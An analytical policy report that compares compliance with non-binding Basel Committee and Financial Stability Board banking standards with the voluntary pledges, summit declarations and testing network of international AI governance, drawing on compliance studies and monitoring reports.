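# What Compliance with Non-Binding Financial Standards Implies for International AI Governance Networks

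## The financial standard-setters and the AI institute network

Soft law consists of written international standards that are not legally binding but that their makers expect governments or firms to follow. Much of the world's bank regulation begins this way. A committee of central bankers and bank supervisors, with its secretariat in Basel, Switzerland, sets standards on matters such as how much capital a bank should hold against losses. National authorities then write those standards into their own rules, although no treaty obliges them to. Artificial intelligence now has somewhat similar arrangements, also without a treaty. Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models and work together in an international network, and governments and companies have signed pledges at a series of AI summits. Whether these arrangements will achieve similar compliance depends a good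 deal on why the financial standards were followed.

### Soft law in banking

In *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance*, the legal scholar Matteo Ortino points out that trade and foreign investment rely mainly on binding international law, while banking relies on soft law together with national law. He gives several reasons. The regulators who negotiate banking standards have no authority to bind their states, yet they want rules that are consistent across borders. Banking is technical and changes quickly, and regulators can revise a soft standard faster than governments can renegotiate a treaty. Large countries also like to keep some room to adjust what they have agreed when their own banks or politicians object.

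A soft standard takes practical effect through transposition, in which a national authority turns the international standard into binding domestic rules. A bank in Toronto or Frankfurt answers to its own supervisor rather than to the committee in Basel, and that supervisor enforces domestic rules that follow the Basel text more or less closely.

### The Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes international standards for bank capital and liquidity (a bank's ability to meet its payments as they fall due). The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of large industrial economies, founded it in 1974. The Committee expanded in 2009 and 2014, and its *Organisation and governance* page lists 45 members from 28 jurisdictions. The members are agencies rather than states, so a country can have more than one. The United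 States has four, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa also have seats. Russia's central bank is still listed but has lost access to meetings.

The Basel Committee generally meets three times a year and decides by consensus. Under its *Charter*, representatives should be senior enough to commit their institutions, for example a deputy governor or a head of banking supervision. A separate group of central bank governors and heads of supervision endorses major decisions. The Committee's small staff is mostly on loan from its members and is based at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank that serves central banks.

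The Committee publishes three kinds of text. Standards set minimum requirements, which members may exceed. Guidelines add detail on how to carry out the standards, and papers on sound practices describe what supervisors and banks already do. Before adopting a standard, the Committee must publish a draft for public comment, normally for 90 days. Its best-known texts are the three capital agreements, Basel I (1988), Basel II (2004) and Basel III, which it wrote after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The agreements centre on the capital ratio, which is a bank's loss-absorbing capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset by a percentage that reflects its riskiness and adding up the results.

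Under the charter, the Committee has no formal supranational authority, and its decisions "do not have legal force". But members commit to applying the standards at home within a period that the Committee sets, and to undergoing reviews that compare their domestic rules with the Basel text. A country that cannot copy a standard literally into its law should seek the closest equivalent. According to Ortino, teams of officials have graded members' rules since 2012 on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and the Committee publishes the results.

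### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities and monitors whether its members carry out agreed reforms. The leaders of the G20, the group of the largest advanced and emerging economies, created it in 2009, during the financial crisis, to replace a weaker forum that the G7 countries had started ten years earlier. Its members include finance ministries and securities regulators as well as the kinds of institution that sit on the Basel Committee, central banks and bank supervisors. In 2024 the FSB had a secretariat of 38 people and 70 member institutions, which were authorities from 25 jurisdictions and 10 international bodies. Those bodies include the Basel Committee and the International Monetary Fund. Larger economies and financial centres get more seats. Russia is also a member of the FSB, but according to the FSB's member list,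 the Russian authorities have agreed not to attend for now.

The FSB looks for weak points in the financial system, coordinates the specialised standard-setters and writes its own principles to fill gaps between them. It also reports to the G20 on which members have kept their commitments. In Ortino's account, the G20 makes the broad political decisions, the FSB turns them into a work programme, and the Basel Committee writes the technical standards for banks. He argues that the G20's role matters for compliance because a head of government who has publicly endorsed a standard, as G20 leaders did with Basel III in November 2010, risks losing some credibility if the country then ignores it.

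Like the Basel Committee, the FSB decides by consensus and cannot bind a state. Article 23 of the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) reads, "This Charter is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." Article 6 nevertheless commits member jurisdictions to implement international financial standards and undergo periodic peer reviews, in which officials of other members assess their rules or practice.

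### Why states might follow standards that do not bind them

Basel standards are not legally binding, yet Ortino finds that national authorities have widely implemented them, including in countries that are not on the Committee. These countries can give their views through a consultative group but have no part in the Committee's decisions.

Scholars and officials usually credit four conditions:

- **Shared expertise:** the people who write the standards are specialists from central banks and supervisory agencies, and many of them go home to apply what they have written.
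- **Market penalties:** investors and lenders may take a country's departure from the standards as a sign that its banks are weak, and charge those banks more or leave.
- **Dominant home jurisdictions:** a few jurisdictions, chiefly the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, have great influence over the standards and can place extra requirements on foreign banks whose own regulators are laxer.
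- **Peer pressure:** officials who fall behind on an agreed standard lose standing with the colleagues they will have to negotiate with next time.

One condition can take effect through another. In Ortino's account, a bad published grade damages a country's standing with its peers, and possibly with investors and foreign regulators. He thinks it is too early to know how well this works.

### The international network of AI institutes

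In this report, an AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. TIME reported that the British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of the first AI summit, to gain the technical capacity to judge the safety of the newest models themselves. They are now called the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and other governments have since set up their own.

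Gina Raimondo, then US secretary of commerce, announced a network of these bodies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its founding document is the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, the last place went to Kenya, although Germany and Italy had both signed the statement and were potential members. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. The US Department of Commerce named ten initial members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France and the European Union.

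The membership had not changed by July 2026. All ten members except Kenya also have a central bank or supervisor on the Basel Committee, so the network is largely a subset of the governments that already cooperate on banking. China, India and Brazil, which belong to both financial bodies, are not members of the network.

The members described themselves as "technical organisations" in their mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by ISED, Canada's industry department. They agreed to work together on research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development. They also agreed that a risk assessment of an advanced AI system should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility. Governments and charities promised more than $11 million for research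 on AI-generated content.

Joint testing has been the most concrete part of the work. In the first exercise, specialists from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its general academic knowledge, its command of different languages, and its tendency to make things up when it should have kept to a given text. The main finding was that small differences in testing method could change the results. This is a problem for any future standard, because two institutes testing the same model may get different results. By the time the directors met in Vancouver in 2025, the network had moved on to testing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. According to Australia's Department of Industry (2025), this third exercise had two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the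 one on cybersecurity.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's press release announcing the new name, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the change as a focus on the science of measurement. The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator, a role in which it helps to shape the joint work but has no authority over the other members.

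The network completed its first best-practice document at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary by AISI, the British institute, lists what the guidance covers: defining an evaluation's purpose, choosing suitable benchmarks, making evaluations comparable, keeping logs, finding errors and eliciting capabilities. Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a poor score reflects the model rather than a clumsy test. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. Members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

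All this guidance is about how to measure. It sets no maximum level of danger for a model, whereas a Basel capital standard specifies how much capital authorities should demand. The network also has no power to make a developer hand over a model, to delay a release, or to oblige a member government to adopt its guidance. Its members have not promised, as Basel Committee members do in their charter, to write common standards into domestic rules by a given date and let others check that they have done so. Some may have legal powers over AI companies at home, but those come from domestic legislation.

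### The AI summits

The network grew out of a series of international AI summits, which continue separately. The summits bring together heads of government, ministers and company executives, and usually produce a declaration or a set of pledges.

- **Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, November 2023:** the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement by governments on the risks of advanced AI.
- **Seoul, May 2024:** the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges by companies, and the Seoul Statement of Intent.
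- **Paris, February 2025:** a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.
- **New Delhi, February 2026:** the New Delhi Declaration and two voluntary commitments by AI companies and other organisations.

The next AI summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* page describes it as the fifth.

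*Setting the Agenda for Global AI Governance* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, traced a shift in the themes of successive summits from "safety" to "action" to "impact". The United States, the United Kingdom and China all adopted the New Delhi declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations initially adopted it, and the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92. Broad support was perhaps easier to get because the text requires so little. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and in several places the signatories merely "take note of" an initiative. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, one of the two commitments that accompanied the declaration concerns evidence on how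 AI affects jobs, skills and productivity.

The financial bodies and the institute network compare as follows.

| | Basel Committee and FSB | Institute network |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Basel Committee: 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. FSB: 70 institutions in all, made up of ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions and 10 international bodies | Institutes or government offices from nine countries and the European Union |
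| Output | Minimum standards, guidelines, principles, progress reports | Joint tests, research agendas, guidance on evaluation |
| Addressees | National authorities, which then regulate banks | Third-party evaluators and the institutes themselves |
| Monitoring | Peer reviews, published grades, reports to the G20 | No review of whether members follow the guidance |
| Sanctions | None in law; possible costs with peers, investors and foreign regulators | None |

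## How far countries have really complied with financial standards, and why

Compliance with the Basel standards can mean that governments have written the standards into domestic rules, or that banks actually hold enough capital. Governments have a good record of writing the rules, though they have slowed down in recent years. Banks and supervisors have a more mixed record of putting them into practice. Anyone who uses finance as a model for AI governance needs to know which record they are relying on.

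### Adoption of Basel I, II and III

Basel I spread furthest beyond the countries that wrote it. About a dozen countries negotiated it in 1988, and all of them put it into domestic rules. By the late 1990s, according to the political economist Bryce Quillin, more than 100 countries had implemented it, though he notes that nobody made a systematic political effort to bring in countries outside the original group.

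That figure needs careful interpretation because Basel I set minimum practices and left each country wide discretion over the details, so two countries could both comply and still have rather different rules. In *The effects of international soft law on state behaviour*, Quillin (2004) treated compliance as a matter of degree when he examined the credit-risk rules of 18 developed countries between 1988 and 2000. He has also described Basel I as a standard that regulators worldwide "want to be seen to be enforcing", which does not mean that they all enforce it.

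Members implemented Basel II less evenly at first. The United States was its main promoter but had not implemented it when the financial crisis began in 2007. Meanwhile, non-members kept adopting Basel standards. Jones (2020) points out in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* that the standards suit large international banks with trillions of dollars in assets, but that countries with young financial markets and small domestic banks are implementing them too.

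A count of the countries that have adopted Basel II and III would reveal little about compliance, because both are large packages and a regulator can take the simpler parts and leave the rest. *Basel standards and developing countries*, a post from MFW4A, a partnership for financial development in Africa, encourages regulators in poorer countries to choose selectively. It warns of the risks of wholesale adoption and advises them to work out to what extent they need the standards at all.

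### Unfinished reforms

The record for Basel III is more detailed, at least for members. In 2025 the G20 asked the FSB to review how far governments had carried out the reforms agreed since the crisis. Randal Quarles, a former chair of the FSB, led the review. The FSB's interim report, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), draws on monitoring that the FSB and the standard-setters had already published.

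Members had adopted much of the 2010 part of Basel III, in many cases well after the deadline. They had not finished adopting the 2017 part, which revised how banks calculate their risk-weighted assets. The gaps were most widespread in the market-risk rules, which cover losses on a bank's trading positions, and the rules on credit valuation adjustment (CVA), which cover the risk that a derivative contract loses value because the other party has become less creditworthy. Members had made more progress with other pieces, such as the output floor, which limits how far a bank can reduce its risk-weighted assets by using its own models.

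| Jurisdiction | State of the 2017 rules in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | Proposal of 2023 failed to win acceptance; no new timetable |
| United Kingdom | Start set for the beginning of 2027; market-risk rules final but delayed |
| European Union | Market-risk rules final but delayed |
| India | No steps on CVA or the standard method for credit risk; market-risk rules in draft |
| Brazil | Market-risk rules delayed; no steps on CVA |
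| Argentina and Australia | No steps on market risk or CVA |
| Mexico | No draft rules on CVA, the output floor or banks' own credit-risk models |
| Türkiye | Most rules in draft; no steps on CVA |

Only a few jurisdictions still lacked final rules on credit risk, operational risk and the output floor. But the United States was one of them, so the gap looks much larger when the FSB weights jurisdictions by the size of their banking systems.

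Other reforms have gone better. Governments have largely completed the rules for derivatives that banks trade privately with one another, and the jurisdictions that have not finished account for little of the market. But progress has nearly stopped, and the number of FSB members that comprehensively require such trades to be reported did not rise in five years.

The FSB also lists twelve smaller reforms, and for most of them, all or nearly all members reported that they had finished. The FSB did not always check these reports. For example, every member had reported by 2022 that it had a framework for macroprudential oversight (monitoring risks to the financial system as a whole), but the FSB acknowledges that it did not look beyond the self-reports. Assessments before 2018, including some by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, had indicated that such frameworks might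 need significant further work to be effective.

Governments have generally implemented the reforms they agreed soon after the crisis better than later ones. Quarles wrote of "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation". The interim report suggests that governments may have been more motivated while the crisis was recent, and that the COVID-19 pandemic may then have shifted their attention, but it does not test either explanation.

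The FSB has responded by moving some of its effort from writing policy to monitoring and helping with implementation. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, set out this change in a letter to the G20, summarized in FSB (2025). Markets Media's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026) reported that the follow-up to the interim report went to the G20 in October 2026. The follow-up assesses whether the way the FSB designs its policies makes them easier to implement. The timing is awkward because, according to the FSB (2026), many members are now reviewing their financial rules, partly to help economic growth.

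A country can be late in adopting one financial standard and still fully meet another. Another FSB review, also from October 2026, looked at whether governments could provide temporary public funding to a large failing bank while the authorities deal with it. Of 19 jurisdictions, only the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Hong Kong fully met the standard, the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) reported. The United States and the United Kingdom had both been late with the last Basel III rules. China and the European Union received failing grades, according to Risk.net's *Q&A* (2026) with the FSB's John Schindler.

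China's failing grade also shows that an institution can exist without being ready for use. According to Caixin, China has a deposit insurance fund and a financial stability fund, but neither has reached its target size. The central bank can in principle lend to the deposit insurance fund, but the authorities have not finished working out how.

### Compliance on paper

A country can also adopt a standard in full but supervise its banks so loosely that the standard does not constrain them. Suppose a country's rules match Basel I, which required capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, and a bank has capital of 8 against risk-weighted assets of 100. If the bank writes off loans worth 3 that its borrowers will never repay, its capital falls to 5 and it breaches the standard. If its supervisor lets it keep valuing those loans in full, its reported ratio stays at 8%.

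Western governments and international institutions blamed the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 partly on poor regulation, and they pressed the region to adopt international standards on matters such as bank supervision, accounting and corporate governance. *Governing Finance* (2008), by the political scientist Andrew Walter, found that governments in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand often adopted the standards and then tolerated behaviour that departed from them, for instance by letting weak banks put off recognising their bad loans. Walter called this mock compliance. He expected it where real compliance would cost domestic banks and companies a lot and where outsiders would find it hard to tell whether compliance was real. Governments complied more with standards for publishing economic data, since these cost companies little and anyone can see whether a government has published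 the figures.

Walter (2004), in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?*, doubted that the international institutions assessing compliance had a strong interest in exposing mock compliance, either in East Asia or in developing countries generally.

Hyoung-kyu Chey, another political scientist, described something very similar in Japan, which had helped to write Basel I. He calls it cosmetic compliance, in which the authorities help banks meet the explicit terms of a standard while escaping its purpose. Japan formally complied for most of the period from 1988 to 2003. In the late 1990s, however, its banks had large losses from bad loans and falling share prices, and the authorities kept the reported capital ratios up. They let banks value the shares they owned at the purchase price after the market price had dropped. They also let banks count large amounts of deferred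 tax assets as capital. These are expected savings on future tax bills, which a bank can use only if it earns taxable profits, so they are of little help to a failing bank.

Mock compliance matters for the four conditions in the previous section because most of them depend on what outsiders can see. An investor who looks only at the published capital ratio has no reason to penalise a bank whose supervisor has helped it reach 8%.

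### Studies of why countries comply

In one of the broadest statistical tests, *Compliance and International Soft Law*, Ho (2002) examined which economic and political characteristics were associated with implementing Basel I across 107 countries. Market forces explained part of the pattern, which supports the idea that countries comply to protect their reputation. One of his most robust findings was that democracies were more likely to implement the accord. This fits a theory that democratic governments, which are used to legal limits at home, also take international rules more seriously.

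Ho found some evidence that corruption and divided government went with less compliance. He also found that countries that had been through a banking crisis of their own were less likely to comply, contrary to the natural assumption that they would learn from it. This seems to conflict with the FSB's suggestion that the crisis of 2007–2008 sped up reform. Both could be true if a crisis at home leaves a country with weak banks that cannot afford stricter rules, while a crisis that hits every large economy at once also creates joint political pressure, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. Ho's results are correlations, so they cannot establish that democracy itself makes a government comply.

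Beth Simmons's *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) compares what happens in different areas of finance after a dominant financial centre, chiefly the United States, changes its own rules. The outcome depends on whether other countries gain by copying the new rules, and on whether the dominant centre suffers if they do not. Other countries have their own incentive to copy bank capital rules, because lenders and trading partners prefer well-capitalised banks, so these rules can spread with little political pressure. But a small financial centre may profit from lax money-laundering rules that attract dirty money, while much of the harm falls on other countries. The large economies therefore had to apply pressure, and in 2000 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, began to publish a list of uncooperative jurisdictions.

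Basel I spread to about 90 countries outside the Basel Committee without a campaign to promote it, roughly as Simmons's argument would predict. Her earlier study of binding law, *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000), also found a role for markets. Governments complied more with their legal obligations in monetary affairs when others in their region did, and market competition seemed a likelier cause than open pressure from the IMF.

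Chey disagrees about how far market pressure alone produces compliance. His *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards* looks at South Korea and Taiwan, which adopted Basel I without belonging to the Basel Committee. He argues that their regulators adopted it mainly because they feared that other governments would close their markets to banks that did not comply, and that they worried less about investors charging higher interest rates. He also finds that enforcement by the two countries' own regulators was crucial in getting banks to comply.

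Emily Jones and her colleagues spent four years studying why countries adopt Basel standards even where the market argument should be weakest. Many of these countries' banks have never operated abroad, and the standards were not designed for banks like theirs. The researchers found that reputation was a large part of the reason. Politicians may want to show foreign investors that the country is modern and well run. Regulators may want the respect of their peers abroad, and a bank that hopes to expand may need to reassure regulators in other countries.

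The case studies from this project found different levels of compliance. Rwanda, whose government hoped to make Kigali a regional financial hub, moved ambitiously towards Basel II and III. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks out and used its own banks to finance development, largely stayed away from them. In Angola, the researchers found mock compliance. A reputational motive can evidently produce adoption without much enforcement. This is one reason MFW4A advises regulators to separate the reputational and competitive benefits of Basel standards from the benefits for bank safety.

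### Which conditions seem necessary

None of these studies can fully separate the causes, because the causes tend to occur together. A country whose banks operate abroad also has foreign regulators to satisfy, investors who watch its banks, and officials who attend international meetings. Much of the research also covers only Basel I. Any ranking of the conditions is therefore partly a judgement.

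The condition most likely to be necessary for real compliance is a domestic authority with the power and the will to enforce the rules, rather than any of the usual international pressures. Chey found such an authority decisive in South Korea and Taiwan, and its absence explains much of the mock compliance that he and Walter observed elsewhere.

Countries that did not write the standard also rarely seem to adopt it unless staying out would hurt them. Investors or foreign regulators may penalize them, or their reputation may suffer, and the studies disagree about which matters most. Ethiopia, which had shielded its banks from most of these consequences, saw little reason to adopt the standard.

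Dominant home jurisdictions help to explain why the rules spread so widely, but they put more pressure on other countries than they face themselves. Although foreign regulators could make Korean officials worry about access to overseas markets, none could put comparable pressure on the United States when it delayed Basel II and, later, the 2017 rules.

Shared expertise and peer pressure seem to help countries comply, but not to be enough on their own. Members of the Basel Committee have more of both than anyone else, yet several are years behind on rules their own officials helped write. This does not make expertise or peer pressure unnecessary, since specialists had to agree on a usable standard before anyone could adopt it, and Jones finds that regulators outside the Committee also care what their peers think.

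The conditions also depend on one another. Fear of exclusion gives a government a reason to adopt the standard, and a published capital ratio helps outsiders judge whether it has complied, but the ratio's reliability depends on the country's bank supervisors. In the late 1990s, Japan had internationally active banks, published ratios and a seat on the Basel Committee, but its supervisors still let weak banks look sound.

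## Pledges signed by companies and standards addressed to regulators

The Basel Committee addresses its standards to bank supervisors, who have legal power over banks. The most detailed promises made at the AI summits, by contrast, come from the companies that build the models. The financial record suggests that standards change behaviour mainly where a domestic authority enforces them, and a company can sign a pledge that no authority enforces.

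### From the Basel text to a bank

Basel III's minimum for common equity shows how a standard addressed to regulators reaches banks. In 2010 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's common equity (roughly, its shareholders' money and retained profits) should be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. A European Union regulation made that minimum binding on banks in every member state in 2013. The European Central Bank now checks whether the largest banks in the euro area meet it. A bank with risk-weighted assets of €200 billion needs at least €9 billion of common equity. If it has less, the central bank can stop it paying dividends and, as a last resort, withdraw its licence.

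The bank itself has promised nothing, but the European Central Bank agreed to the standard as a member of the Committee, and it has power over the banks that must comply.

Supervisors who agree to a standard do not always have the power to adopt it. In the European Union, legislators write the capital rules, so supervisors who agree to something in Basel cannot guarantee that it will become law. American bank regulators can issue such rules themselves, yet they have still not finished those for the 2017 part of Basel III. Supervisors can also fail to apply a standard, as Japan's did in the 1990s. But in both cases it is fairly clear which authority failed to act.

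### The Seoul commitments

The AI chain is usually much shorter. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would manage severe risks from its most capable models, by the next AI summit, in France.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, contains eight numbered commitments. The most demanding concern thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them. A company should set its thresholds, explain how it chose them, check how close its models are to crossing them, and describe in advance what it will do if a model crosses one. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep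 the risks below the thresholds.

Governments have a small part in this. Companies should draw on their home governments' views when they set thresholds, and should share with them some details too sensitive to publish, but in both cases only "as appropriate". A company does not need government approval for its framework. It chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly, whereas a bank cannot change the 4.5% requirement.

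Four more companies joined shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, when the UK government updated its official list. They were Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, according to MLex (2025). That brought the total to 20.

Many of the original signatories were not ready by the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that month that most of the 16 had not met the promise in full, and it named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among them. By December 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025):

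| Seoul signatories | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework by December 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Had not published one | 01.ai, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

The second row includes all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also noted.

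The deadline probably had some effect. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of these frameworks in 2025, the year they fell due. But the first companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, before the Seoul pledge. The pledge may have mattered most to companies that were willing to write a framework but had not yet done so. It had little effect on the eight that missed the deadline by ten months or more.

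Publishing a framework is also easier than meeting the terms of the pledge. When METR compared the twelve documents, it found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no conditions for halting development, although the Seoul text covers both. Three of the twelve had no thresholds based on what a model can do, which is not necessarily a breach, because companies can define thresholds in other ways under the Seoul text, such as by estimates of risk. Some of the wording is also weak. For example, xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

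Such wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promise. The Seoul commitments are still voluntary in 2026, and they may now mainly influence legislators, who have begun to require similar documents.

### How companies kept their White House commitments

The closest study of whether AI companies keep their pledges concerns an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments made to the White House by 15 companies in 2023 and by Apple in 2024. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024.

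The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text. For each indicator, a company got one point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase described, and zero otherwise. For example, to get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got this point. Two researchers independently scored every company, then settled their disagreements with the rest of the team.

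The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had the least time to comply, came last with 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI institute access to their models. The highest average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but it includes full marks for companies that made no such models. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

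A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company acted, which doesn't prove that it did nothing. The companies had promised to publish what they did only under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their weights. A bank supervisor can demand confidential records and send inspectors. The White House set up no body to do anything similar, so the researchers had to rely on what companies chose to put on their websites.

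The two scorers also initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, often because the wording left it unclear what a commitment required or how it applied to a particular company. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what counts as fulfilment, fit the kind of company that signs them, and require signatories to publish evidence.

The scores also don't show how much the pledge changed companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices suited the commitments better. If so, that group's high scores partly reflect things the companies would have done without the pledge.

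### The Paris Declaration

Governments and companies jointly signed a pledge on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. The pledge is usually called the Paris Call or the Paris Declaration, and it is separate from the statement from the 2025 Paris summit.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, as well as four civil society organisations, and notes that the declaration was still open to endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, lists nine of each:

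- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn.

Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom are new on the Dutch list, while the Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian one. The official texts also differ slightly. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not.

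*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Only five of the 20 Seoul signatories are on the Dutch list. One of the five, Mistral AI, had not published the framework it promised in Seoul when METR made its count.

The main undertakings vary a good deal in strength:

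| Who | Undertaking | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Create a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | No date, and no agreed level of risk |
| All signatories | Publish the results of evaluations in a standard format | Only "non-sensitive findings" |
| All signatories | Comply strictly with safety standards, under the oversight of national authorities | Only standards that those authorities have set or recognised |
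| Governments | Offer confidential channels to whistleblowers | For concerns about systemic risks, raised on reasonable grounds |
| Governments | Clarify in law who is responsible for large-scale damage | They "recognize the need" for this but do not promise a law |
| Developers | Disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks | No set level of detail |
| Developers | Support testing by independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate" |
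| Developers | Build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within their control |

The promise on independent testing has the most qualifications, including that it be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The declaration does not specify who decides what is appropriate. The developer will presumably decide unless a law gives that decision to someone else. A company that already lets outsiders test its models briefly and on its own terms could reasonably claim to comply. The shutdown promise is firmer and also covers training and internal use, which outsiders can rarely observe.

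The signatories commit in general terms to sharing information about incidents and to early warning systems. On the details, they say only that they see value in strengthening existing arrangements and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The pledge to comply with standards under the oversight of national authorities is the closest to the banking model, because it makes a public authority responsible for overseeing the company's conduct. Its effect depends on whether the authority has a standard to enforce. France could write one for Mistral AI, and Canada for Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have their headquarters in the United States, which did not sign the declaration, and any power the US government has over model releases comes from other sources. The declaration does not oblige signatory governments to write common standards into their own law by a given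 date, whereas the Basel Committee's members undertake to do so.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are less demanding. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held with AI leaders in Scotland in September. The ten principles cover matters such as human accountability and sharing the benefits of AI fairly, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia among the participants but gives no list of signatories. The principles are meant to help people judge their choices. The foundation says their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system", so it would be odd to speak of compliance with them.

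### From pledges to law

Some legislators have now supplied the authority that the pledges lack. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they meet those duties. A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but it still has to comply with the Act. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine these companies was scheduled to begin a year later.

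The code's requirements are much the same as those in the Seoul commitments, but more exact. METR quotes a passage that requires signatories to divide each serious risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must describe a level the model has not yet reached, so a company cannot list only the levels of danger it has already passed.

California's law, Senate Bill 53, is entirely mandatory. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It applies in full only to large developers of the most advanced models, each of which must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A company that ignored its own framework would have faced embarrassment under the Seoul commitments, but in California the attorney general can take it to court and seek a fine.

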